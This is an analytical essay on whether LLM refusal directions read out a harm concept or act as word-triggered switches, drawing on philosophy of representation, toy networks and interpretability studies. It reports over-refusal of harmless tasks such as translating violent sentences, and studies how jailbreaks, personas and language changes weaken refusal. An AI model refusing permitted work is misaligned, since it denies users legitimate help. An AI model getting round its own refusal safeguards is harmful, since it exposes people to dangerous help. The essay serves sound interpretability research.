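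Real training makes a feature's history harder to interpret. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a trained network's function is easier to state than an animal's because developers choose the objective, but that language models go through several training stages with different objectives. A harm feature may exist because it helped predict text, but control refusal because of later safety training. What the feature indicated during safety training is also uncertain. If the people labeling the data also marked rude but harmless requests for refusal, the feature may have gained control because it indicated "something the labelers wanted refused".

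Consistent labeling mistakes are harder to handle. If the labelers always marked questions about killing computer processes for refusal, then refusing them reduced the training error, and it is hard to see how the direction could misrepresent them. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, makes a general objection of this kind to the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Ruth Millikan, who bases content on biological function. There may be no colors in the world. Color experience would then be wrong in the same way every time, which these theories have difficulty allowing for.

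Dretske's theory supports a historical version of counterfactual generalization. Under this theory, two networks with identical weights could represent different things because their training differed, and no intervention on the finished networks would reveal the difference. The relevant experiment is to retrain the network on data in which dangerous words often appear without harm, and harm without dangerous words, and see which of the two comes to control refusal. Lockery and Stich thought the theory was a poor model of human belief but a useful one for animal learning. A refusal direction is probably more like animal learning than human belief.

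### What uses the state

Millikan also appeals to history, but she looks at what the state does for whatever uses it. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she describes a thing's proper function as what things of its type have done that explains why they kept being reproduced. A thing may perform its function only rarely. The eyeblink reflex's function is to protect the eye, even though most blinks may keep nothing out. The truth condition of a state that describes the world is whatever must hold for acting on that state to work as it did when it succeeded in the past.

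Refusing serves its purpose only when the request is harmful, so on Millikan's theory refusal means "harmful" in both A and B, even if most refusals are false alarms. Karen Neander, who also defends a teleological theory, puts more weight on the mechanism that produces the state. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, most of them flies. Roughly, Millikan would say the frog's state represents food, and Neander would say it represents something small, dark and moving. Neander would probably say that refusal in B represents dangerous words, so the network would count as accurate on her theory but inaccurate on Millikan's.

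Neander's version fits causal dependence better than Millikan's, because it depends on what the producing mechanism responds to. Millikan's supports the four criteria less than any other theory here does, because a direction could fail to follow harm in most new cases and still have the function of reporting harm. Her definition also suits gradient descent less well than Dretske's, since training modifies one set of weights instead of copying many and keeping the successful ones. Harding notes that developers abandon less successful models, so there is some selection between models, but it seems too coarse to explain a single direction inside one model.

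In conceptual-role theories, a state's meaning depends on everything it is connected to, including what leads to it and what follows from it. A state that represents harm would affect not only whether the model refuses, but also whether it warns the user, what it answers when someone asks if a plan is dangerous, and how it judges a character in a story. Network A's harm unit has a little of this role, since it also feeds the output that reports harm. Network A's refusal value has less, because it leads only to refusal. On this view, the refusal value doesn't fully inherit the harm unit's meaning, even though the harm unit completely determines the refusal value.

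These theories support ablation dissociation and modularity, because if you can remove or alter two states separately, they have different roles. The difficulty is again how to account for error. If every connection contributes to meaning, the link from "kill" to refusal is part of what refusal means and can't be a mistake. Any further training would also change the meaning of nearly everything in the network. A defender can reply that only some connections matter, but then needs a principle for choosing them.

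### Reports that are also commands

All of these theories were built mainly for states that describe the world, but a refusal direction also guides what the rest of the network does. Millikan introduces the distinction between descriptive and directive representations with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. A list used as an inventory is descriptive, because if it doesn't match what is in the bag, the list is wrong. A shopping list is directive, because if the two don't match, the contents of the bag are wrong.

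Some states both describe and direct. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come and eat. The call works only if there is food, so it describes ("here's food now"), and its function is to bring the chicks, so it also directs ("come here now and eat!"). Millikan assumes that the call leads the chicks straight to the action, without their first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and drawing a conclusion. She named such states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*, and regarded them as more primitive than pure descriptions or pure commands.

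Refusal in A is both a report that the request is harmful, because of its inputs, and a command to refuse, because of its effects. A direction can therefore control behavior and still be a readout. Only a free-standing switch can't also be a complete readout. B's refusal value can also be both a report and a command, with "dangerous word" as its report.

The harm unit is a better candidate for pure description, especially in network D, where a persona can block its effect on refusal. A feature that a model uses to refuse, to warn and to answer questions about danger isn't tied to one action. But "harmful" may be what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes a thing and recommends an attitude toward it. Millikan's examples are "rude", "glorious" and "graceful", and she suggests that the inner states such words produce may also do both. A model that learned about harm from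 human writing could have learned some of the disapproval along with the description.

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the idea, combined with the core of Millikan's theory, implies that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu, which removes much of the reason for having the category. If Artiga is right, calling refusal a pushmi-pullyu state doesn't distinguish it from other representations. But the criteria depend only on the distinction between refusal's inputs and its effects, which the objection doesn't affect.

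Whether the command half counts as content at all is a separate dispute. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes directive representations from mere triggers, which reliably cause one particular behavior. A motor neuron can make a muscle contract in only one way, so saying that it represents the command "contract" adds nothing. A state in the premotor cortex (a brain area that prepares movements) can cause grasping with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object. It represents grasping because it can produce the same outcome through different behaviors.

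One could test this for refusal by steering along the refusal direction while preventing the model from using its stock openings. If the model still declined in some other way, by changing the subject or offering a harmless alternative, the direction would represent something like "don't help with this". If it answered the request, the direction would be a trigger for certain phrases. Ward also requires that fine changes in the state produce fine changes in the outcome, and a direction that only turns refusal on or off might not qualify. Philosophers who model representations as signals between a sender and a receiver tend instead to treat a signal as more of a command the more tightly it is tied to one action. Ward replies that they start by assuming the signal is a representation, which is what is in question.

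### Tests for neural networks

Harding sets the choice between theories aside and turns widely shared conditions into tests. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** a probe can read the property from the activations.
- **Use:** the network does its task worse when researchers remove that information and leave everything else alone.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property, at least in principle. When they are, moving them toward the correct value should improve the output.

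Harding gives the example of a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If the model took "waltzes" for a verb, correcting that part of the activations should correct the judgment. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) test the third criterion in the opposite direction. They patch in information from an input that has the property and check whether the model now treats an input without the property as if it had it.

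Suppose the property is harm and the task is to refuse only harmful requests. The refusal values in A and B both carry information about harm. To test whether the networks use it, we can fix the refusal value at its average, so that it is the same for every request. Each network can then do no better than answer everything, which is right 55% of the time, down from 100% in A and 95% in B. Strictly, fixing the value also removes information about dangerous words, which breaks the rule about leaving everything else alone, but Harding expects researchers to relax that rule in practice. Both values can also misrepresent harm. In B, the network wrongly refuses the question about killing a process, and lowering the value corrects this. In A, the same correction works after someone has steered the network into refusing a harmless request.

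By these criteria, refusal represents harm in both networks. In B it also accurately represents dangerous words, so the criteria alone can't determine whether the wrong refusal comes from a false representation of harm or from misuse of an accurate representation of the words.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) keeps the information condition and splits the use condition into three. The system must be able to exploit the information a state carries about a property, doing so must enable robust behavior related to that property, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. Yetman drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. For example, a driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with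 a map that is wrong about all the other streets.

The examples show that a false representation need not cause failure. They don't seem to count against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible, and the highway map is a representation with errors. Dropping the criterion would also make refusal harder to interpret, because without some account of misrepresentation we would have no basis for saying that an over-cautious model has mistaken a harmless request for a harmful one rather than responded correctly to a word.

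Yetman's emphasis on robustness is more helpful. In A, refusal matches harm however the mix of requests changes. In B, the match falls from 95% to 75% if all four combinations of word and purpose become equally common. This is a reason to say that refusal in B is about words, but not a conclusive one, because Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

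Harding's criteria ask whether a network uses information for a particular task. Yetman also objects that a representation should help explain behavior across many tasks, as a map helps with any journey in the city. That is reasonable for a general theory of representation, but Harding's narrower question is better for deciding between readout and switch, provided we ask it about the harm unit instead of the refusal value. Both networks use the harm unit to report whether a request is harmful, but only A uses it to refuse.

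Testing whether a concept causes a model's labels requires removing that concept cleanly, which is difficult in practice. Lovering and Pavlick trained classifiers on 18 kinds of image, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two stroke styles. They could remove one concept from a model's representation and leave the others readable, but they could not show that the removed concept had caused the model's labels in the way Fodor's theory requires. They removed only one direction for each concept, so the models may have used information that remained.

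## Does the behavior direction change when the concept feature is changed?

In the toy networks, refusal can match harm on every request without depending on the harm unit. Under the causal dependence criterion, a behavior direction depends on a concept feature if changing the feature changes the direction's value while we hold every other route to the behavior fixed.

The second half of that definition matters in network B, where replacing a harmless request with a harmful one changes both the harm unit and the refusal value, but refusal changes only because the new request contains a dangerous word. To test whether refusal depends on harm, we have to change h and leave k and m alone. We must still let anything that comes after h change, because any effect on refusal passes through it.

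### How much of the effect passes through the concept

Mediation analysis can measure how much a behavior direction depends on a concept feature. To measure how much refusal depends on harm, we compare the value of the refusal direction, r, on a harmless request and a harmful one. The total effect is r on the harmful request minus r on the harmless one. We then run the model on the harmless request again, but set the harm feature to its value on the harmful request. The resulting change in r is the indirect effect through harm, and dividing it by the total effect gives the share that harm mediates. If r is 2 on the harmless request and 10 on the harmful one, and patching the harm feature raises it from 2 to 8, harm mediates 6/8, or 75%. Starting from the harmful request and setting the harm feature to its value on the harmless one may give a different share.

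This measure is useless if the patch copies too much. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying one layer's entire residual stream at every token position reproduces the total effect exactly, provided that the two inputs have the same length. The whole layer therefore mediates 100% of the effect in any transformer, whether refusal is a readout or a switch. Patching only the concept feature avoids this form of the triviality problem.

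Adding both a dangerous word and a malicious purpose to a request that has neither has a total effect of 1 on refusal in toy networks A, B and C, and in D while the persona is off. In A, setting h to 1 and leaving k and m at 0 raises refusal from 0 to 1, so harm mediates 100% of the effect. The same change does nothing in B, so harm mediates 0%. C also fails, with 0%, because h does not affect b, even though C refuses exactly the same requests as A. D passes while the persona is off, but changing h has no effect while the persona is on.

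The network that training left halfway between A and B, with b = 0.5h + 0.5k, scores 50% on this pair. It would score 100% if both requests contained the dangerous word and differed only in purpose, because the word would then contribute nothing to the total effect and the remaining 0.5 would all pass through h. Researchers often match the wording of their pairs for good reasons, but a high score on matched pairs doesn't show that the word has no influence on b.

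### Dials and switches

Mediation does not measure how finely a concept controls its effects, a property philosophers of biology call causal specificity. The usual example is a radio, where the power switch and the tuning dial both affect what you hear, but only the dial lets you choose the station. The idea became prominent in a dispute, similar to the triviality problem, over whether genes are special among the many causes of an organism's development. In *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, Ferreira Ruiz (2021) describes how philosophers came to use specificity mainly to argue against the view that all these causes are on a par, and occasionally to argue for it.

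The philosopher James Woodward had made specificity part of his theory of causal explanation, and Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to measure it. The measure is the mutual information between interventions on the cause C and the resulting effect E:

I(Ĉ; E) = Σ p(ĉ) p(e | ĉ) log₂ [p(e | ĉ) / p(e)]

The hat means that an experimenter sets the value of C instead of observing it. In Network C, the harm unit carries 0.99 bits about refusal on ordinary requests, because the two always agree. But if we set the harm unit at random, refusal doesn't change, and the measure is 0.

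Suppose a variable inside a model has four values, for fraud, weapons, drugs and hate speech, and the model writes a different reply for each. If we set the four values equally often, each reply has an overall probability of 1/4, but a probability of 1 once we know which value we set. Each value then contributes 1/4 × log₂ 4, or half a bit, for a total of 2 bits. An on/off variable can carry at most 1 bit, and only if we turn it on half the time. If we turn it on once in a hundred times, it can carry at most 0.08 bits. Griffiths and colleagues therefore held that specificity isn't well defined until we choose a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

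A refusal direction that only turns refusal on and off could still be a perfect readout of a yes-or-no harm concept, but this limits what the direction can explain. If all four kinds of harm activate it to the same degree and the replies still differ by kind, then information about the kind of harm must reach the reply by another route.

### Tracing refusal back to its inputs

In a real model nobody has labeled the harm unit, so researchers must find upstream features before they can change them. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) worked backward from the refusal direction in the small chat model Gemma-2-2B-IT. They took the direction's value at layer 15, on the last token before the reply, and computed its gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5. This gradient is the direction in which a small change at layer 5 would raise the refusal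 value fastest. They then looked for features that point the same way as the gradient. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

The researchers wrote three requests that the model answers but is close to refusing. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the features that would raise refusal most included sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while those that would lower it most included social gestures, farewells and greetings. For a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, the top refusal-raising features included death and infectious disease, and for getting a client to transfer money they included scams and concealment. When the researchers added one of these refusal-raising features to the prompt's tokens, usually at about the highest strength it reaches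 in ordinary text, the model refused. Randomly chosen features changed the refusal value less.

The refusals also matched the added feature. With the infectious disease feature, the model declined to help with "a potentially dangerous pathogen", and with the scam feature, it declined to explain how to scam people. Steering along the refusal direction gave refusals with different content. So the topic features seem to have some of the specificity of a dial. But as in the yoga example, a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it refused, as a commenter on the post also noted. A topic feature could raise the refusal value through one mechanism and separately influence the words the model uses.

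This is good evidence that the refusal direction depends on something upstream, but these features are closer to the dangerous-word input k than to the harm unit h. Turning on the dangerous word can cause refusal in network A too, if the purpose is already malicious. Telling A from B would also require adding the topic feature while holding a later harm feature at its original value. Refusal would then still rise in B but not in A.

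Gradients can also miss dependence, which is why the borderline prompts were needed. In network A, a request with neither a dangerous word nor a malicious purpose gives k + m − 1 = −1. A small increase in k leaves this negative, so h stays at 0 and the gradient is 0, even though k matters. Lee and colleagues suspected a similar problem with requests that the model already refuses. They chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote the three prompts by hand, so the experiment shows what can push a borderline request into refusal but is weaker evidence about ordinary refusals.

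Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for an intermediate step between harm and refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they selected 20 sparse-autoencoder features that strongly influenced refusal. They treated the features that appeared in all seven sets as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the others as harm features. Multiplying the harm features by −3 lowered the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Multiplying random features by −3 lowered the refusal features by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

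These percentages don't measure the share of the effect that the harm features mediate, because multiplying a feature by −3 changes it four times as much as removing it does (from 2 to −6, say, instead of from 2 to 0). If the effect were proportional to the change, removing the harm features would lower the refusal features by only 12 or 13%. The feature search is also a problem, because Yeo and colleagues considered only the ten features in each layer whose vectors were closest to the refusal direction. Subtracting such a feature lowers the refusal value directly, because the residual stream carries the subtraction forward. This would happen even if no later layer computed refusal from harm. Random features don't control for this direct effect, so features equally close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm would have been a better comparison.

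Their results on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request) also point to other inputs. In Llama, successful jailbreaks lowered the refusal features by 40% relative to plainly worded versions of the requests, but lowered the harm features by only 10%. In Gemma, the refusal features fell by 73% and the harm features by 49%. If these features capture most of the model's representation of harm, something besides harm lowers refusal in Llama, much as the persona does in network D.

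### Harm or morality at large?

The most informative patching study so far, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), compares refusal with moral judgment in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2. It uses pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as asking for help embezzling an employer's funds and asking for help handling them honestly. Patching content from one request's run into the other's changed the value along the refusal direction, measured at the token where the model is about to reply. It also changed the value at that token along a judgment direction, which separates approving from disapproving moral verdicts.

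Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the patch to a moral basis, a set of up to 16 directions that capture how activations differ between morally loaded and neutral text. The transfer R(k) is the effect of patching only the top k of these directions, divided by the effect of the full patch.

| Moral directions patched (k) | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
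| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

As directions are added to the patched basis, transfer to moral judgment keeps increasing, while transfer to refusal levels off after three directions. Patching a single harm direction instead gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, and patching random directions gave almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm, whereas moral judgment depends on moral content more broadly.

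The evidence that refusal depends little on the moral basis is fairly good. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, 23 from the original run and 19 from a replication, and the 95% interval for the last figure runs from 0.13 to 0.41. About 76% of the difference that the pairs make to refusal lies outside the moral basis. The contrast with judgment is less certain. For a simpler three-direction version of the moral subspace, judgment transfer exceeded refusal transfer by 0.21, but the interval, from −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the larger gap at 16 directions and estimates that about 140 pairs would settle the question. The replication added no data on judgment.

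I would put less weight on the claim that refusal depends only on harm. A transfer of 0.33 means that two thirds of the effect does not pass along the harm direction. In the first 23 pairs, the full patch changed the refusal value by 0.083, the moral subspace alone by 0.028 and the harm direction alone by 0.026. Because the last two numbers are nearly equal, Reblitz-Richardson infers that almost all of the moral subspace's effect is harm. But two patches can have effects of the same size without carrying the same content. When Reblitz-Richardson removed harm from the moral subspace, the effect fell by about half, to 0.013. That is below the 0.024 that the experiment could reliably detect, so it may be noise. If it is not, about half of the moral subspace's contribution to refusal lies outside the harm direction.

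On these numbers, refusal in OLMo-3 looks like a partial readout of harm. A third of its input follows the one measured harm direction, some may come from other moral content, and most is unexplained. The unexplained part could reflect wording, since only one request in the example pair contains "embezzle", or harm that the model represents along other directions. The experiment also measured the refusal direction, not refusals themselves. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded set, which left few refusals to study.

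Reblitz-Richardson ran similar tests on other models, and the results differ a good deal.

| Model | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer | Harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, refusal incorporates as much of the moral basis as judgment does, and harm alone accounts for less. The two rows for OLMo-3 show that the result depends heavily on the layer. The gap between refusal and judgment shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10 at layer 12, but refusal transfer there is still only half of Llama's. Qwen falls in between, with a gap of 0.12 across 19 pairs (interval −0.04 to 0.25), a result Reblitz-Richardson calls indeterminate.

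The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, writes out its reasoning before it replies. Reblitz-Richardson did not patch it, and the evidence from its refusal direction is correlational. Within the written reasoning, the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. At an earlier token the cosine with harm is 0.977, but that figure means little because the two directions come from overlapping examples there. Reblitz-Richardson tested the dependence on harm more directly by changing the reasoning. With an inserted argument that the request was harmful, the model refused all seven of the harmless requests tested. With an argument that the request was innocent, it answered six of ten harmful requests, and five of the same ten in a repeat. Refusal in this model depends on its reasoning about harm, although an inserted argument changes the text the model reads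 as well as the concept.

In these results, whether refusal is a readout depends on the concept. Refusal in OLMo-3 depends weakly on the moral basis and somewhat more on harm, while refusal in Llama depends more on the moral basis than on harm. If further training led both models to condemn a legal business practice that harms nobody directly, Llama's refusals would probably shift more than OLMo-3's. Any claim of dependence must therefore specify the concept and the directions that represent it.

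### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

In network A, the test sets h to 1 while k and m are 0, a combination that no request produces. Holding other routes fixed tends to create combinations like this, because concepts and their cues normally change together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods often produce activations outside a model's natural distribution. We can see all of network A's weights, so we know the combination causes no problems there. In a language model, a similar combination might activate circuits that no ordinary request activates, and a researcher could mistake their effect for evidence that the behavior direction depends on the concept feature.

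One precaution is to check how unusual the patched activations are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score the replies of other models), measures the distance between a patched activation and the average natural one, adjusted for how much each dimension normally varies. It flags distances above 2, then classes a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference between the inputs, and as potentially misleading otherwise. The second rule is crude, because a real dependence would also produce a large effect. On a full residual stream, one would also have to set the distance threshold by measuring natural activations, because a typical natural point in a normal distribution with 4,096 dimensions is already at a distance of about 64.

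Patching only one direction creates a subtler problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output through a dormant path, one that normally plays no part in the difference between the two inputs. Suppose an activation has two entries and later layers use only the second. A harmless request produces (0, 1) and a harmful one produces (4, 1), so only the first entry tracks harm. Replacing one whole activation with the other doesn't change the output, because the second entry is 1 in both.

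We can also patch the harmless activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The harmful activation has the value 5/√2 on this direction and the harmless one has 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2). The harmless activation becomes (2, 3), and its second entry rises from 1 to 3. The diagonal direction now passes both tests researchers usually apply, because it tracks harm and patching it changes the output. But it tracks harm because of the first entry, while patching it changes the output because of the second.

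Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a task where a language model must choose between two names in a sentence. A direction inside one layer appeared to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere that did encode position, and confirmed it by tracing how the model computes and uses it. They argue that patching the residual stream is less likely to produce the illusion than patching the hidden units inside a layer, where many directions have no effect on the output.

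Researchers dispute whether "illusion" is the right word. The example can also be seen as two real pathways that cancel. Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (2, −1), which lowers the second entry by 2 and exactly offsets the first patch. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers contain pathways that cancel perfectly. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues rejected the dormant-path interpretation in a 2024 reply.

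Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a check that works under either description. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, 2 and −2 add up to 0. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remaining parts must together change the output in the opposite direction. Methods that learn a direction by rewarding larger effects tend to find such parts. On a movie-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect that the network itself produces.

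Reblitz-Richardson's patches are reasonably reliable here. The directions came from contrasts between activations and were not trained to change refusal. The effects of the moral subspace and of everything outside it added up to 1.10 times the full effect, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.35, so there is no sign of large effects that cancel each other out. Other researchers can easily make the same comparison by reporting the effect of the whole-state patch next to that of the concept feature.

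### When changing the concept has no effect

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose a network has two copies of the harm unit and refuses if either is on, so that b = max(h₁, h₂). On a harmful request, turning off h₁ changes nothing because h₂ is still on. A researcher who knew only about h₁ would conclude that refusal doesn't depend on harm. But turning on h₁ for a harmless request does cause refusal, so adding a redundant feature can have a large effect even when removing it has none.

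Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered 129 two-choice questions with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful intention. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, although strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. One explanation is that the model collects evidence of harm over many layers, so suppressing one feature leaves the rest of the evidence in place. The features also miss part of the activations, according to the note, and the missing part interacts with the refusal feature.

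An intervention can also miss a dependence if it is made at too late a layer. At layer 16 of Llama, Reblitz-Richardson found that adding harmful content raised the refusal value by 0.142, but removing it lowered the value by only 0.014, which is indistinguishable from no effect. At layers 8, 12 and 14, removing harmful content lowered the value by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.20. Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal in Llama is determined before layer 16. A researcher who had tested only that layer might have concluded that refusal does not depend on harmful content.

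Or the researcher may have changed the wrong feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and to text about green things. Suppressing one changes a model's answer about the color of grass from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other doesn't affect that answer, but it changes the model's answer to a request for the hexadecimal code for green. Both features track the concept, but they control different behaviors. A model could likewise have one harm feature that it uses to discuss dangerous things and another that it uses to refuse. If changing the first doesn't affect refusal, the next step is to try the other harm features, separately and together, and at earlier layers.

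## Does the behavior follow the concept to new cases and through changes in the concept?

Patching changes a concept feature artificially, but unusual requests and further training also change it naturally. Under the counterfactual generalization criterion, a readout should follow the concept both on unusual requests and after further training. An extension test keeps the model fixed and uses inputs where the concept appears without its usual surface cues, or the cues appear without the concept. A revision test changes the concept itself, without training the behavior, and checks whether the behavior changes too.

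### The two tests on the toy networks

In the toy networks, the cues do not match the concept when a request has a dangerous word (k = 1) or a malicious purpose (m = 1) but not both. Networks A and C pass the extension test because they answer both kinds of request. B fails because it refuses the question about killing a computer process. D passes while its persona feature is off but answers harmful requests while the feature is on.

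A and C agree on every possible request, so an extension test can't separate them, but a revision test can. Suppose the network learns that a malicious purpose makes a request harmful even without a dangerous word. The only changes are that the weight from k into the harm unit falls from 1 to 0 and the constant rises from −1 to 0, so the unit now computes h = m.

A malicious request in innocent words has k = 0 and m = 1. The harm unit's value on it has gone from 0 to 1. Refusal in A copies the harm unit, so it also goes from 0 to 1. In C, the second unit still has its old weights and gives max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so the network answers the request even though its harm unit labels it harmful.

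| Network | Refusal before the change | Refusal after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D, persona off | 0 | 1 |
| D, persona on | 0 | 0 |

In the network halfway between A and B, b = 0.5h + 0.5k. Here b goes from 0 to 0.5, and whether the network refuses depends on its threshold.

Real training can also change refusal's own weights. If the same training had also changed C's second unit to b = m, C would refuse the request too, although its refusal still wouldn't depend on h. Setting the harm unit back to its old value of 0 distinguishes the two models, because refusal falls to 0 in A but stays at 1 in the retrained C.

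The change must also affect the concept, not just its inputs. In the earlier example of a solvent that turns out to be an ingredient of a poison, the model might store "dangerous substance" as a feature that both harm and refusal use. Learning about the solvent would then turn on k, and a malicious request involving the solvent would cause refusal in A, B and C alike. The example distinguishes a readout from a switch only if the switch's triggers are narrower than "dangerous substance", such as particular words.

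### When wording and harm come apart

The cleanest extension test varies wording and harm independently. In an informal experiment posted online, a researcher did this with nine models, from DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B. The 80 prompts formed 20 sets, each with a harmful command, a harmless command, a harmful statement and a harmless statement. The harmful and harmless versions differed as little as possible. For example, a command to create ransomware became a command to create a screensaver.

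The researcher measured each prompt's value along a direction meant to capture refusal, then calculated how much each factor contributed. The measure was partial eta squared:

η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

Averaged over the nine models, the difference between commands and statements scored 0.638 and the difference between harmful and harmless content scored 0.083. In 77% of the comparisons, the harmless version had the higher value.

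This direction is not a readout of either harmful content or harmful requests. A readout of harmful requests could reasonably ignore statements that contain no request, but it would then be high only for harmful commands. That would produce an interaction between the two factors, and the interaction score was 0.002.

This direction also differs from the standard refusal direction because it was built from 15 pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", so it reflects how models word refusals and agreements. The researcher used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This method normally subtracts the average first, which here would remove whatever the 15 differences have in common. A second direction, built the same way from harmful and harmless commands, did even worse at separating harm (0.006, against 0.613 for commands and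 statements), but the same objection applies to it. The experiment's design is more valuable than its results, and other researchers could apply it to the direction that Arditi and colleagues found and to the refusals themselves.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Mood Matters* that models represent harm about equally well whatever the grammatical form of a request, but that refusal depends partly on the form. This fits a mixture of readout and switch better than either alone.

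### The same harm in another language

Translating a request changes its words but not its harmfulness. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used translation to study Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it replies. They took pairs of malicious and benign requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and calculated a harm direction for each language by difference-in-means.

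The directions were nearly the same across languages. At layer 11 of 19, the English direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which averaged 0.95 with one another. Refusal rates differed much more. Kompella and Mahajan's clearest figures are for a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages.

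The harm signal in Sarvam-30B was stronger in English, which could explain why the switch works best there even though the languages share the concept. The result looks like a failed extension test but may not be one. The average harmful and harmless activations were 37.4 apart in English, compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. If the model refused whenever the signal exceeded 30, it would refuse a typical harmful request in English and answer the same request in Hindi, even though refusal depended only on the harm signal in both. Similar directions show that the languages share a concept, but not that the concept is equally active in each.

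Steering results support this reading. Kompella and Mahajan tested harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had previously answered, adding the harm direction at layer 10 at every step of the reply. The model then refused 65% of them (95% interval 50% to 78%), along with 4% of benign requests. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. Refusal in these languages can therefore still follow harm when the harm signal is strong enough.

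They also found signs that the later steps differ by language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. For each language, they listed the ten experts in a layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm. The overlap between the English list and those of the Indian languages (shared experts divided by all experts on either list) averaged 0.43 at layer 11 and 0.03 at layer 18, about what chance would give. A weak harm signal and a weak connection from harm to refusal could both contribute.

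One could tell these apart by comparing requests with equal harm values instead of equal meanings. If the model still refused more often in English, language would be affecting refusal through something other than the strength of the harm signal.

When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction in a single pass through the model, the effect on refusal words disappeared before the last layer. The model refused only when they added the direction throughout the reply. In a model that reasons first, a researcher who looks only at the end of the prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that refusal doesn't depend on harm. They ran this test only in Sarvam-30B, so the result may not apply to models that reply immediately.

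### Harmless tasks on alarming text

The opposite test keeps the alarming words but makes the request harmless, for example by asking for a translation of a violent sentence. Refusing such a request is an over-refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied over-refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Over-refusals | Requests | Rate |
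|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 18 | 49 | 36.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 13 | 47 | 27.7% |
| Finding keywords | 155 | 645 | 24.0% |
| Labeling parts of speech | 3 | 186 | 1.6% |
| Reordering the words | 1 | 186 | 0.5% |

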